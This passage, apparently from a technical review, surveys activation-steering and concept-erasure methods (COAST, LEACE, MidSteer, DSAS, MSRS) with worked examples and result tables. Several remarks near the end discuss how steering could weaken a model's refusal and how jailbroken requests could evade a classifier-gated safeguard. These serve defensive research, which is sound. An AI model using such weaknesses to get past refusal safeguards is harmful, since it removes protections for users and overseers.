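| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Most of COAST's advantage over vector addition therefore probably comes from what it shares with Slerp. Both keep the activation's length, and both set each token's required alignment with d in proportion to its current alignment. With α set to 0.5, a token with an alignment of 0.4 moves to 0.2, while one with an alignment of 0.02 moves only to 0.01.

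The experiments also made little use of Σ. The researchers scaled it so that its largest eigenvalue was 1, then took a single step of size 0.3 from the Slerp solution. Without the two constraints, this step would undo 60% of the change along the most heavily penalized direction, but only 0.6% along a direction penalized a hundredth as much. More steps might improve the results or reveal a weakness in the objective.

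That weakness follows from the linear solution. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ favours directions in which activations vary little. An unregularised least-squares probe does the same, and it can point almost entirely along directions that have no effect on the output. Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with second moments of 1 and 0.0001, and the target direction is proportional to (1, 0.1). Among changes whose dot product with (1, 0.1) is 1, the one with the least measured damage is about (0.01, 9.9), with damage of about 0.01. If the model uses only the first coordinate, this edit has about 1% of the intended effect. The measured damage is low because the edit hardly does anything, so low damage does not necessarily mean precise control. COAST's fixed length rules out such a large movement, but its edits are still biased towards low-variance directions.

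### Erasing an attribute with the least change

An older method minimises the change when the goal is to delete an attribute. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute. They then derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For an attribute with two values, it is

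h' = h − m × [mᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

where m is the difference in means, μ is the overall average and Σ is now the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction measures the attribute along the probe's direction, Σ⁻¹m, but the edit moves the activation along m. Ordinary projection removal uses m for both.

Erasing part of speech, such as noun or verb, at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte when the edit accounted for correlations between coordinates. An earlier method that also equalises the averages, but ignores those correlations, raised the loss to 3.24, so more than half of the damage it did was avoidable.

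Least-change erasure can still affect correlated attributes. In the formality and length example, 80% of formal replies are long and 80% of casual replies are short. The table shows the average activation for each kind of reply before and after erasing formality. The last column uses a later method from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025). This method makes the smallest edit that also preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen label, here length.

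| Reply | Before | After LEACE | After erasure that preserves length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, long | (1, 1) | (−0.24, 0.26) | (0.38, 0.63) |
| Casual, long | (−1, 1) | (−0.95, 1.03) | (1.50, 2.50) |
| Formal, short | (1, −1) | (0.95, −1.03) | (−1.50, −2.50) |
| Casual, short | (−1, −1) | (0.24, −0.26) | (−0.38, −0.63) |

Both methods make the formal and casual averages equal, but LEACE also lowers the average length coordinate of long replies from 1 to 0.41. The second method keeps this average at 1 but doesn't preserve the coordinate in each reply, since it raises casual long replies to 2.5 and lowers formal long replies to 0.63.

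After either edit, a classifier that looks only at long replies can still detect formality. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises whenever two binary attributes are correlated. Making one attribute linearly undetectable overall either removes all linear information about the other from the activations or leaves the erased attribute linearly readable within at least one group of examples with the same value of the other attribute.

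Their alternative equalises the averages within each group. In the example, it would change the first coordinate but not length, which would still help predict formality. They tested it on image embeddings, including chest X-rays, where it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE. They did not test it on steering.

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) connected this theory to steering. They proved that removing the difference-in-means direction erases a concept with the least change to the activations if the activations have a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Activations in language models rarely meet these conditions.

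MidSteer also extends the method from deleting a concept to replacing it with another. The common approach subtracts twice the activation's component along the steering direction, which reverses that component. Because this reversal works in both directions, using it to replace horses with motorcycles in an image model also made prompts for motorcycles produce something closer to horses. MidSteer instead measures the source concept and replaces it with a matching amount of the target, which left the output for motorcycle prompts almost unchanged.

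Ordinary steering and MidSteer were both used to try to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B. A judge model scored the presence of four unrelated concepts, such as creativity and mathematics, from 0 to 10 on prompts that called for them. At the highest strength reported in the main results, ordinary steering lowered the average score from 8.46 to 3.11 and did not reduce toxicity. MidSteer kept the average at 8.48 and reduced the toxicity score from 0.37 to 0.28. At a lower strength, ordinary steering also preserved the unrelated concepts but had almost no effect on toxicity.

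### Steering only where it is needed

Vector addition edits even text that needs no correction. Projection removal subtracts only the part of an activation that lies in the target subspace, so it leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component there. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used projection removal in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* to reduce toxicity by 34–38% in two versions of Mistral-7B. Their edit also affects anything else stored in the toxicity subspace.

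Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a separate control on the strength, which works with any steering method. At each layer, they train a logistic classifier to distinguish text with the unwanted behaviour from neutral text, using 32 sentences of each. During generation, the classifier gives every token a value g between 0 and 1, and the edited activation is

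h' = (1 − g)h + g × steered h

If ordinary steering adds 10 units, a token with g = 0.9 moves by 9 units and one with g = 0.05 moves by 0.5.

The researchers tested how well this method, DSAS, reduces toxicity. For each steering method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies. The last three rows show earlier methods that also adapt to the input.

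| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference in means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference in means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

DSAS also improved the other two steering methods in the study, although on Qwen2.5-7B neither combination did as well as CAST. All methods had the same limits on lost performance. Steering neutral text less allows stronger steering on toxic text within those limits, so the benefit appears as lower toxicity.

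In a demonstration of DSAS on a harmless topic, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With ordinary steering, the model continued with text about programming. With DSAS, it kept writing about the old man, even at twice the overall strength. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, DSAS removed the bananas, but in one version the story continued "He lives in the file". DSAS adjusts how strongly an edit is applied, so an edit that damages the text can still do so wherever the classifier detects the unwanted behaviour.

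DSAS also requires neutral examples and a classifier that can recognise the unwanted behaviour. If the classifier is uninformative, every token gets a similar value and DSAS behaves like ordinary steering. A classifier that works on typical inputs may still fail on unusual ones. This matters for safety because Goyal and Daumé found that jailbroken requests can look more like harmless requests than plain harmful ones do.

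### Steering several attributes in separate subspaces

When a researcher steers several attributes at once, each edit can interfere with the others. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by giving each attribute its own subspace. Their method, MSRS, has four steps:

1. Average the activations on a dataset for each attribute, and use the leading directions of these averages as a shared subspace.
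2. For each attribute in turn, remove the shared subspace and the subspaces of earlier attributes from its activations. The leading directions of what remains become its private subspace, so attributes with more varied activations get more dimensions.
3. Train an edit within the combined subspace, starting from these directions.
4. Train a small network alongside it to give each dimension a weight from 0 to 1, depending on the activation. A penalty discourages weight on the private subspaces of other attributes.

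The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The researchers steered truthfulness together with bias, and instruction following together with refusal. ITI steers selected attention heads, and ReFT trains one subspace for all the attributes. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Truthfulness (%) | Accuracy on bias questions (%) | Instruction following (% wins) | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
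| No steering | 27.5 | 60.8 | 12 | 0.49 |
| ITI | 36.5 | 61.2 | 23 | 0.28 |
| ReFT | 29.6 | 63.7 | 30 | 0.45 |
| MSRS | 34.9 | 64.5 | 36 | 0.53 |

ITI made the model slightly more truthful than MSRS did but hardly improved its answers on bias. ITI also improved instruction following but lowered the refusal score. MSRS improved both attributes in each pair.

These gains peaked at two or three attributes and weakened from five onward. With nine or ten, some attributes did no better than without steering, or did worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few attributes, such as refusal and style, come to dominate the shared subspace. MSRS also took 120 milliseconds per token, compared with 102 without steering.

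Mixed training data are another limitation. In one test, coherence data replaced part of the helpfulness data. Performance held up until coherence data made up about 55% of the total, then dropped sharply at around 61%. The test mixed examples of two attributes, so it doesn't show what happens when every helpful reply is also more coherent.

The separation is only geometric, so orthogonal directions can still interfere after later layers mix them. MSRS also chooses its initial directions by how much activations vary along them, regardless of their effect on the output. Multi-task DAS is more direct because it penalises changes in the model's answers about other attributes. Jiang and colleagues tested general ability and found that most benchmark scores rose slightly. This suggests that little ability was lost, but it also means that the edits changed more than their targets.

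### What each method protects

A vector for brevity might also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. COAST would protect refusal only to the extent that refusal affects the activations used to estimate Σ. Ordinary web text contains few refusals, so the protection would probably be weak. A researcher could strengthen it by adding conversations with refusals to the reference text.

The methods of Holstege's and Jiang's groups need a list of attributes. They could take refusal into account if the researcher listed it, but they would not specifically protect any attribute left off the list. DSAS needs no such list, but it does need neutral examples of the inputs it should leave alone. Users may want short answers to every harmless question, so the neutral examples for a brevity edit would have to be harmful requests. The classifier would then turn the edit off when it recognised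 a harmful request, but a jailbreak might prevent it from doing so.

COAST could also protect a listed attribute, because its framework can weight some features more than others. Suppose the target direction is (1, 0), the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), and Σ initially penalizes movement equally in all directions. The plain edit moves the activation by 0.6 along r. Adding 10rrᵀ to Σ changes the edit with the lowest penalty to (1, −0.65), which moves the activation by only 0.08 along r. Nguyen and colleagues describe such weights but did not test them. Their value would depend on finding the right r, and in experiments by Li and colleagues, removing the standard refusal direction from steering vectors reversed only a small part of the vectors' effect on jailbreaks.
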